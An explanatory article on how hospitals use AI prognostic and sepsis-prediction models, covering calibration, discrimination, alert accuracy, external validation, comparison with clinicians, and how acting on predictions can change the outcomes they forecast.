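# AI prognosis in clinical care: how health workers use it, when to trust it and how to validate it

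## What a prognosis is and how AI systems supply one

A prognosis is an estimate of what will happen to a patient over a stated period, usually given as a probability. Doctors and nurses have always made such estimates, mostly from experience. Many hospitals now also get them from software that uses the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's tests, notes and treatments.

For example, a 74-year-old man whose lung cancer has spread might be admitted to hospital with pneumonia. On his second morning, a system estimates his risk of dying within 30 days at 30%. The ward nurse sees a coloured flag beside his name, and the ward doctor sees the figure in his chart. The palliative care team, which relieves symptoms and helps seriously ill people plan their care, receives a daily list that includes him and every other inpatient whose risk is above 25%. This software is a decision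 support system, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves them to decide what, if anything, to do.

The 30% is an estimate for a group of patients. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted frequencies match the observed ones, about 30 of every 100 patients with records like his will die within the month. The estimate can't be used to tell whether he will be one of them. If he goes home and lives another year, that alone does not make the estimate wrong. The period matters as much as the percentage, because a patient with a 30% risk of dying within 30 days is in much more immediate danger than one with a 30% risk over a year.

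A diagnosis describes a patient's present condition, such as pneumonia, and a scan or a culture can often confirm it within days. Nobody can check a 30-day prognosis until the 30 days are up, and by then the staff have treated the patient. A treatment recommendation also depends on what the available treatments do and what the patient wants.

His prognosis is easier to confuse with a prediction of how much he would benefit from treatment. Suppose intensive care would lower his risk from 30% to 29%, and would lower the risk of a woman in the next bay from 10% to 4%. She would benefit six times as much, even though his risk is three times hers. A prognostic model (a procedure that turns information about a patient into a prognosis) normally supplies only the 30% and the 10%, and these assume the kind of care that similar patients received in the past. Estimating the 29% and the 4% requires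 comparing treated with untreated patients, preferably in a randomised trial. A hospital that sends its highest-risk patients to intensive care first may therefore pass over the patients who would benefit most from it.

### From the record to the ward

Early each morning the software collects the man's age, diagnoses, latest blood tests, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level from his record, and perhaps phrases from the notes. Models vary considerably in the data they use. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that 42% relied mainly on the record's coded and numeric fields, while 19% also drew on clinicians' written notes. Smaller shares of the studies used insurance claims, patients' own reports or wearable sensors.

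The model then combines these items. In a common design, each item adds to or subtracts from a total, s, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The man's total is −0.85, which gives a probability of 0.30.

The hospital then applies a threshold of 25%, which puts him on the palliative care list. The hospital chose that number, and it does not follow from the mathematics. With a threshold of 10%, the team would receive many more names, mostly of people who will survive the month, while with 50% the list would be short and he would not be on it.

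Hospitals also choose what happens when a patient's score is above the threshold. The软件 can display the score in the chart, where only staff who open the chart will see it, add the patient to a list for staff to work through, or send an alert that interrupts them. Some hospitals let the software call for help itself. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation of an alert that automatically activated the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside of a deteriorating patient.

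AI systems also vary in how they word a prognosis. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, tested two forms on cancer doctors. The absolute form gave a life expectancy, such as 18 to 24 months. The relative form rated the prognosis as good, intermediate or poor compared with the doctor's other patients. A relative prognosis helps a busy clinic decide whom to see first, but it gives no length of time, and the same patient could rank as poor in one practice and intermediate in another. An absolute prognosis doesn't change with the mix of patients, but it depends more on the model's calibration.

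### Missing tests and omitted facts

A late test result can change the estimate even when the patient's condition hasn't changed. Suppose that a raised lactate, a blood marker that climbs when tissues lack oxygen, contributes 0.9 to the man's total. If the laboratory is late with the result and the software fills the gap with a normal value, his total falls to −1.75 and his risk to 15%, so he drops off the list.

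Some models use the fact that a value is missing as information. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so patients without one do better on average, and a model can learn that pattern from past records. This often improves the estimate but makes it depend on a particular hospital's ordering habits, so a new policy of testing everyone on admission would make it less reliable. Late entries also cause errors. If a nurse measures blood pressure at six and enters it at eight, a model that runs at seven uses the overnight reading.

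Summaries can also cause this problem. Suppose a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) condenses forty pages of notes and leaves out a scan report of new tumours in the liver. A doctor who relies on the summary will underestimate the risk, and so will any model that takes the summary as input. This omission is probably harder to catch than a missing blood test result, which leaves an empty field, because nothing in the summary shows that the scan report was left out.

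It is unclear how often such omissions distort a prognosis, but there is evidence that language models miss information in records. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a Stanford-Harvard research network's review of the most influential clinical AI studies of 2025. In some of those studies, models working in simulated health records sometimes lost context, overlooked critical information or confidently followed a wrong path. The models of 2026 are stronger, and the simulated tasks were not prognoses, so the studies show that models can make such errors but not how often they make them now.

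### Fixed scores, trained models and language models

The oldest systems are fixed scores. A clinician, or the record software, gives points for a short list of findings, adds them up and reads the risk from a table. The points are the same in every hospital, and anyone can check the sum by hand. Palliative care has several such scores, including the Palliative Performance Scale and the Palliative Prognostic Index. *Case report*, a clinical paper on predicting survival, reports that these tools are not always accurate and are not routinely used.

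Developers build a machine-learning model by giving software the records of many past patients and what happened to them. The software adjusts the model's weights until its estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Such a model can use hundreds of items, follow their changes over time and allow for combinations, such as a pulse rate that matters more in a patient with a fever. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the largest American supplier of health records, is a well-known example. Handler finds the evidence for clinical AI most consistent for prediction from large bodies of data. In one hospital study, a model using wearable sensors predicted deterioration 8 to 24 hours before the standard alerts.

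Large language models can be used for prognosis in two ways. They can extract facts from free text, or summarise it, for a clinician or another model to use. They can also estimate a patient's risk of death directly from the record when asked. This estimate looks just like the output of a trained risk model, but it is not necessarily based on any count of past patients, and it may change if the question is reworded.

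The best figures on adoption come from the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. They found that 69% used predictive AI (the paper also gives 66%, the share using both predictive and generative AI). The most common use was predicting the course or risks of inpatients, at 70% of hospitals, and 59% used it to find high-risk outpatients. The survey's definition of predictive AI includes models without machine learning, so these figures don't show how many hospitals used fixed scores and how many used trained models.

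Use of generative AI, which includes large language models, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. Most of that growth came from software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation. Uses closer to prognosis were rarer. About a third of hospitals (33%) used AI to summarise charts for nurse handovers, and 26% used it to do so when a patient moved between care settings.

Doctors may have an AI tool available without using it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026. It found that 81% use or are aware of AI in their practice. That figure includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offers, while 72% had worked at least one application into their own practice. AI was used for chart summaries by 28%, up from 12% in 2024, and for help with diagnosis by 17%. Risk prediction is not among the seven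 current uses that the survey report charts, but it is among those that doctors expect to take up. Of the doctors who thought it relevant to their work, 41% already used it or expected to within the year.

About seven in ten hospitals predict inpatient risks, but few doctors mention it. Many doctors may not count a score built into the patient record as AI, or it may be mainly nurses and rapid response teams who see the scores. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, reports that 32% of nurses use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and administration, but this does not establish which explanation is correct.

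The models that researchers publish and the models that hospitals use may overlap less than a reader of the literature would assume. Only 17% of the studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed had reached live testing or clinical use, and two thirds included no test of the model outside the data used to develop it. Of the American hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the supplier of their record system.

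### Why clinicians want help

Advocates of these systems usually start by claiming that clinicians are too optimistic. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which clinicians significantly overestimated survival for up to 70% of their patients. The studies disagree widely, and 70% is the top of the range.

*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid et al., 2016) covered 42 studies with more than 12,000 estimates. When clinicians estimated how long a patient would live, the typical estimate was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. In the pooled results, the median predicted survival was 44 days and the median actual survival was 25 days, but White and colleagues warn against relying on these figures because the studies differ so much. No profession was consistently more accurate than the others.

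The most informative single study is *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), which covered 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. A doctor and a nurse agreed on a prediction of "days", "weeks" or "months" for each patient, and they were right 62% of the time. Of the 697 errors, 503 were too optimistic and 194 too pessimistic. But when the same clinicians estimated the probability of surviving 30 days, the doctors' average was 58% and the nurses' 60%, and 60% of the patients survived. Averages like these can hide large errors about individuals, but they suggest that part of the optimism comes from the form of the question. White and colleagues also saw signs that clinicians do slightly better with probabilities. The clinicians often missed imminent death, and doctors had identified only 94 of the 251 patients who died within a week.

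Most other studies also find that clinicians are too optimistic. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* cites Japanese research on 2,036 patients in which 45% of estimates were too long and 35% were about right. In *Patient and physician expectations regarding disease and treatment of advanced HCC* (Nault, Sritharan and colleagues, 2024), a study of advanced liver cancer, the median predicted survival was 18 months, compared with an observed 13 months. However, the eight oncologists in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* were too pessimistic for 43.5% of their 200 patients and too optimistic for only 23%. Clinicians often seem to be too optimistic, more so in some settings than others, but studies show more consistently that their estimates for individual patients are inaccurate.

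A prognosis matters because it often determines when doctors and patients discuss the patient's goals and wishes. Guidelines advise cancer doctors to discuss goals once life expectancy falls below a year, but according to *Actual and Missed Opportunities for End-of-Life Care Discussions With Oncology Patients*, most discussions of end-of-life wishes happen about a month before death. The prognosis itself can also come late. In the Netherlands, patients qualified for end-of-life care when a doctor gave them less than 90 days to live. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* found that the doctors were formally correct in nearly nine cases out of ten, but that half of the patients died within 15 days of starting this care.

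Many patients never discuss their illness and wishes with a clinician, or the discussion goes unrecorded. According to Parikh and colleagues, 40% of patients with advanced cancer die without either palliative care or advance care planning, which means deciding ahead of time what treatment they would want. In *Serious illness conversations and quality of end-of-life care*, 20% of 311 patients with blood cancers had a documented conversation about their illness and wishes. *What are you afraid of?* found that 85% of 101 cancer patients on Canadian general wards had a resuscitation instruction in their charts, but fewer than half had a documented conversation about hopes, concerns or values. Clinicians on those wards named uncertainty about prognosis as one obstacle. They also named language barriers and lack of time, which a better estimate would not remove.

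## How the accuracy of a prognosis is measured

Checking a prognostic model requires comparing its estimates with the known outcomes of a large group of patients. Discrimination measures whether patients who died had higher estimated risks of death than those who survived. Calibration measures whether the estimated risks match the share of patients who died. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

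The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher estimated risk of death. Ties count as half. Suppose two patients died, with estimates of 40% and 15%, and three survived, with estimates of 20%, 10% and 5%. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, missing only the pair in which the patient who died had an estimate of 15% and the survivor had 20%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

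Doubling every estimate gives the patients who died 80% and 30%, and the survivors 40%, 20% and 10%. The AUC is still 0.83, because every pair has kept its order. But a doctor who reads 80% will probably have a very different conversation with the family from one who reads 40%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example from diagnosis, a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

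Checking calibration reveals this error. Calibration has to hold at every level of risk, so researchers usually check it with a calibration plot, which compares predicted risk with observed frequency across the whole range. A cruder check compares totals. If the estimates for 200 patients add up to 30 expected deaths and 45 patients die, the model underestimates risk on average. Passing this check proves little, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The doctors in the study by Stone and colleagues passed it and still missed most of the imminent deaths. Good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. On a ward where 5% of patients die, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is well calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't help anyone decide whom to see first.

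Models with similar AUCs can differ widely in the risks they predict. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) built three models from the same records, with AUCs of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. Above a predicted risk of 30%, one model overestimated deaths and another underestimated them, while the third underestimated them at all levels of risk. Flagging the 2% of patients at highest risk required a cut-off of 33% for one model, 27% for another and 15% for the remaining one. A hospital that swapped one of these models for another and kept its old threshold would get a very different list of patients. Yet studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

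### How often an alert is right

Once a hospital sets a threshold, each estimate either triggers an alert or doesn't, and other measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who don't. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value, which differs from both sensitivity and specificity and depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

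An alert for death within 30 days might have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 50 die, it would flag 40 of those who die and 95 (10%) of the 950 survivors, so 40 of its 135 alerts, or 30%, would be right. In a sicker group of 1,000, of whom 200 die, the same alert would flag 160 of those who die and 80 of the 800 survivors, so 67% of its alerts would be right.

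The risk of death among patients without an alert also differs between the groups. In the healthier group, 10 of the 865 patients without an alert die (about 1%), compared with 40 of 760 (about 5%) in the sicker group. A doctor who moves between the two wards should therefore trust an alert more on the sicker ward and be less reassured by its absence there.

The calculation is quicker with odds. This alert is eight times as common among patients who die as among survivors (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of death by eight. Odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 8 to 19 (30%), and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 8 to 4 (67%). This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, and they often don't, because a sicker ward also has more survivors who look as if they might die.

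Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful. Net benefit, a different measure, measures whether acting on the model's alerts does more good than harm by weighing correct alerts against false ones.

### What a 30% risk means for one patient

The 74-year-old man's 30% is a figure for patients with records like his, and it would change if he were placed in a different group. Suppose that 12% of all men in their seventies with pneumonia die within 30 days, 30% of those whose records resemble his, and 46% of those who also can't get out of bed. He belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this the reference class problem and concludes that truly individual risks do not exist. A model's developers choose the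 group each patient is compared with when they choose which facts the model uses.

The nurse may know that he hasn't left his bed since he arrived, which isn't one of the model's inputs. If being bedbound is twice as common among similar patients who die as among those who survive, his odds of dying double from 3:7 to 6:7, and his risk rises to 46%. This is the right way to add a missing fact, but in practice hardly anyone knows how large the factor is. The model's estimate may also already reflect his frailty through a low albumin (a blood protein that falls in serious illness), in which case the nurse would be counting part of it twice.

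The estimate is also uncertain. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, shows a range beside each figure. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months and a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The whole interval is high, so a doctor can use it. The paper contrasts it with an interval from 8% to 89%, which would be too wide to be of much use. Intervals are wider for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the developers had data on few such patients. Most tools show no interval, so the doctor can't tell how well supported a figure of 30% is.

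Even when a model displays an interval around its estimate, the interval usually covers only how much the estimate would change if the developers had drawn different patients from the same population. Barreñada and colleagues measured how other factors affect estimates in the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. They defined 594 reasonable ways to build a model, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour, the handling of missing results and the hospital that supplied the patients (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each version on 100 different samples and applied all 59,400 resulting models to the same 100 women.

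With one fixed method, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned 22 percentage points on average when each model was trained on 400 patients, and 4 points when it was trained on 10,000. Across all the methods and hospitals, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients, and for one woman it was 99. More data largely removed the variation due to sampling but hardly reduced the variation due to methods and hospitals. The average AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, stayed at 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so it would not have revealed the disagreement between models.

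The figure of 39 points may not apply to prognosis in general. Cancer was common among these women (37%), which widens the spread, and the larger training sets were synthetic. But every model used the same six items of information, and real developers would also choose different items, which could widen it further. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of prognosis for heart and circulatory disease in English primary care, similarly found that modelling choices considerably changed individual patients' predicted risks without showing up in the standard measures. It estimated that 3.8 million patients in England could end up on the wrong side of the threshold for statins depending on the model.

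Barreñada and colleagues do not think this makes models useless. A model can improve decisions across a population even if its estimates for individuals are unstable, and two equally useful models can lead to different treatment decisions for the same person. But this instability makes it hard to give much weight to small differences around a threshold. The man is on the palliative care list because his estimate of 30% is above the 25% threshold, but another competent team's model could easily have given him 22%.

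### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

Developers normally begin with internal validation, which tests a model on patients from the same population as those used to build it. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. The results are often worse because the patients, the records or the treatment are different.

The mix of patients matters most for the AUC. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of models from Epic, the record supplier. Epic's End-of-Life Care Index had an AUC of 0.89 in the company's own figures and 0.76 in the pooled outside studies. The AUC was 0.82 among adults of 65 and over and 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer. This difference is expected, because it is much easier to rank a fit 66-year-old and a dying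 one by risk of death than to rank two people who both have advanced cancer. A hospital that runs such a model only on its cancer wards should expect an AUC closer to 0.73.

A model can perform about as well as its developer reports. The Epic Deterioration Index had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80, though AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

A model's accuracy can also change over time. If treatment improves, a model built on older records will overestimate risk even if it still ranks patients well. Sudden changes can make the ranking worse too. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUC of a mortality model at City of Hope, an American cancer centre, fell in late spring 2020, when the pandemic postponed visits or moved them online, and rose again that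 summer.

Many models have never been tested this way. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models* (Tsokkou, Konstantinididis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies that predicted complications after bowel cancer surgery. External validation was limited, and none of the studies met all the criteria of a standard quality assessment.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It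 flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined a successful prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Its inputs even included antibiotic orders. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question.

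The model's poor result at Michigan was typical of this version. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.65, and in one group of nine hospitals the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

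Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was clearly better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which ran on the same patients with its scores hidden. Most alerts were still false: with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Sepsis was rare at the site with the highest AUC (0.92), and 20% of flagged patients there developed it. Alerts were correct more often, 26% of the time, at a site with a lower AUC (0.85) but far more sepsis.

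The sepsis model's score runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't a percentage. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The meaning of a score also varies between health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a nurse who moves between them can't rely on her old sense of a "high" score.

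Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the sepsis model on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from that department, and those patients are easy to rank below the ones who stay, which raises the overall AUC. The 0.75 is the more relevant figure for a ward doctor, whose patients have all been admitted.

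Measured accuracy also depends on how scores are counted, because the model produces a new one every 15 minutes. Most studies reduce each stay to its highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did this for 31,951 stays in Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) and found an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead assessed the stays hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

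The hourly count is closer to what staff experience, since they respond to alerts as they arrive. It is also strict, because an alert ten hours ahead of sepsis counts as false. The figure of 0.62 is probably low for a well-prepared hospital, because the Boston hospitals used the version without local training. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over the same eight hours with a locally trained version.

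In Boston, predictions were least accurate for older patients. The AUC was 0.87 in patients under 34 and 0.75 in those over 69, who accounted for more than half of all sepsis cases. Among patients without sepsis, nearly a third of the over-69s triggered an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of the under-34s. Differences by race were small, and Wong and colleagues likewise found that the underlying rate of sepsis explained any such differences. But their definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If staff overlooked sepsis more often in one group, those patients would be counted as not having it, and the comparison would not reveal the disparity.

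### How systems compare with clinicians

A model with a modest AUC may still be useful if clinicians' predictions are less accurate. Zachariah and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of the two, at City of Hope. Whenever one of 74 oncology clinicians ordered a new treatment for metastatic cancer, the ordering software prompted them to say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. A machine-learning model also made a prediction, which the clinicians couldn't see. The researchers collected 3,099 pairs of predictions for 2,041 patients.

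The clinicians identified about 30% of the deaths, so the researchers set the model's threshold to identify the same share. Of the patients the clinicians expected to die, 34.8% did, compared with 60.0% of those the model flagged. The model found as many of the deaths while flagging about half as many patients. When the clinicians and the model both predicted death, they were right 68.6% of the time, but they both predicted only one in eight of the deaths.

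The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They answered yes or no to "Would you be surprised?" instead of estimating a probability, so their answers couldn't show which of two patients with the same answer they thought was more likely to die. The reported AUCs of 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the clinicians therefore probably overstate the model's advantage. The clinicians had also just chosen to start a treatment, which may have made them hopeful.

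The model's advantage came mostly from patients who were very close to death. When the researchers excluded visits in the last 36 days of life, its alerts were correct about as often as the clinicians' were. Its correct predictions came a median of 28.5 days before death, compared with 37.5 days for the clinicians. Identifying patients this close to death is useful because clinicians often miss them, but it leaves less time to plan.

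These results come from one centre and from a model that used 493 items of coded and numeric data. They can't be applied to language models or to models trained on whole health records, which can also use clinical notes. A fair test of those systems would have both the systems and clinicians estimate a probability for the same patients at the same moment, and would compare calibration as well as ranking.

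A sepsis warning adds little once the doctor has started treatment, so the practical test is whether the model warns before clinicians act. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by clinicians. The second version does better on this too. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it detected, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

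Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Their hospitals kept the scores hidden from staff. Staff in the four health systems could see the alerts, so some orders that seemed to confirm an early warning may have been responses to it.

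## When a prognosis changes the outcome it predicts

A prognosis can change what happens to a patient, because staff read it and act on it. A prognosis is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because people acted on it. The 74-year-old man's doctor might read his 30% risk of death, decide against intensive care, and lose a patient whom intensive care would have saved. A prognosis is self-defeating if it fails to come true because people acted on it. For example, the doctor might respond to the same 30% by checking on him every hour, and notice his falling oxygen level in time to save him. Computer scientists call both effects performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys.

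*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: someone must believe it, someone must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the action must help bring about the predicted result. If the action prevents that result, the prediction is self-defeating. Mertens gives the example of a woman who tests positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has her breasts removed to prevent it.

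Staff can believe a prediction without good reason. Mertens describes monitors that display a coma patient's predicted outcome before a neurologist has reported on it, and suggests that unquestioning acceptance may be the norm for some automated tools. Staff are less certain to act on a prediction than to believe it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps: the clinician considers the recommendation, decides how to respond, and carries out the intended treatment or fails to. If clinicians rarely use an installed model in their decisions, it will change very few outcomes.

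### How a harmful model can become more accurate

When a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, doctors often reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a policy harms patients and whether the usual measures of accuracy would reveal the harm.

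The paper starts with a hospital that has given a treatment to either all patients of some kind or none of them. A model then divides these patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, and the hospital treats only those whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The paper calls the model harmful if either group has a worse expected outcome under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. This sense of "self-fulfilling" is more technical than the ordinary one and includes some models that do good.

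Their example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, which means the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

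A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUC. A centre treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. The model predicts exactly these rates, 60% and 40%, and has an AUC of 0.60. The centre then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%. In the slow-growing group 60 still survive, but in the fast-growing group only 20 do, and the same predictions now have an AUC of 0.71.

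There are now 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 4,800 pairs the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the patient who died had a fast-growing one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,000 both patients had the same kind of tumour, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is therefore 6,800/9,600, or 0.71. The model ranks patients better than before because 20 more people have died, which widened the gap between the groups.

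Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps patients with good and poor prognoses alike, but the hospital gives it only to those with a good prognosis, the model's AUC can't fall. This is true however accurate the model was beforehand, so good results in external validation don't protect patients from being denied a treatment that would help them. In their simulations, this harmful pattern appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

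A rising AUC can also be good news. It depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
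| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

In the radiotherapy case, checking calibration would have revealed the problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and the centre now observes 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on past patients remains so in use only if, for every group, either the treatment policy is the same as before or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both on past patients and in use has therefore not changed treatment in a way that affects the outcome it predicts. It may still be useful. If the 74-year-old man's 30% estimate prompts the palliative care team to visit him, ease his breathlessness and learn what he wants, the estimate can stay perfectly calibrated.

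Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model, which in this case would hide the harm. If the centre's analysts lower the estimate for fast-growing tumours to 20%, the model will match the new outcomes exactly and pass later calibration checks, but patients with these tumours will keep dying at the higher rate.

These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The model uses one feature with two values, the earlier policy was the same for everyone, the hospital always follows the threshold, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Real models use many features, and doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and sometimes override advice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so the proofs can't show how often models in use do this kind of harm. The researchers also don't recommend using the table to evaluate new models. But one counterexample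 is enough to show that a good AUC after deployment doesn't prove a model safe.

### A warning that looks wrong because it worked

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, using a hypothetical model that predicts septic shock. The model identifies ward patients with sepsis who are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevents the drop in blood pressure in some patients.

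Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of shock each, and early treatment halves that risk. Only 20 patients go into shock, instead of 40. The model then appears to overestimate risk twofold, and 80 of its 100 alerts look false, although 20 of those 80 patients avoided shock because the alert led to early treatment.

A model retrained on these records would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and the risk goes back up to 40%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the general problem that retraining helps only briefly because the new model changes the data again.

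But a false alert leaves much the same record, with a warning, treatment and no shock. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently staff follow the model's advice, because if they usually do, a fall in accuracy may be a sign of success. High adherence is weak evidence of success on its own, because staff can also treat patients who were never going to develop shock. A comparison with similar patients whose staff had no access to the model is more informative, ideally in a cluster-randomised trial.

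Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain results like the Epic sepsis model's low AUC in Michigan. A useful alert can lower its own AUC, but the different definitions of sepsis already explain much of the Michigan result.

### Withdrawing life support

Some decisions make it impossible to find out whether the prognosis was right. Mertens imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake. Both have a poor prognosis, doctors withdraw life support from both, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, so the prognosis changed only how Avery died, but Blake would have recovered. Nobody can tell the two cases apart afterwards, and both deaths seem to confirm the prognosis, so the doctors don't learn that they were wrong about Blake.

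According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

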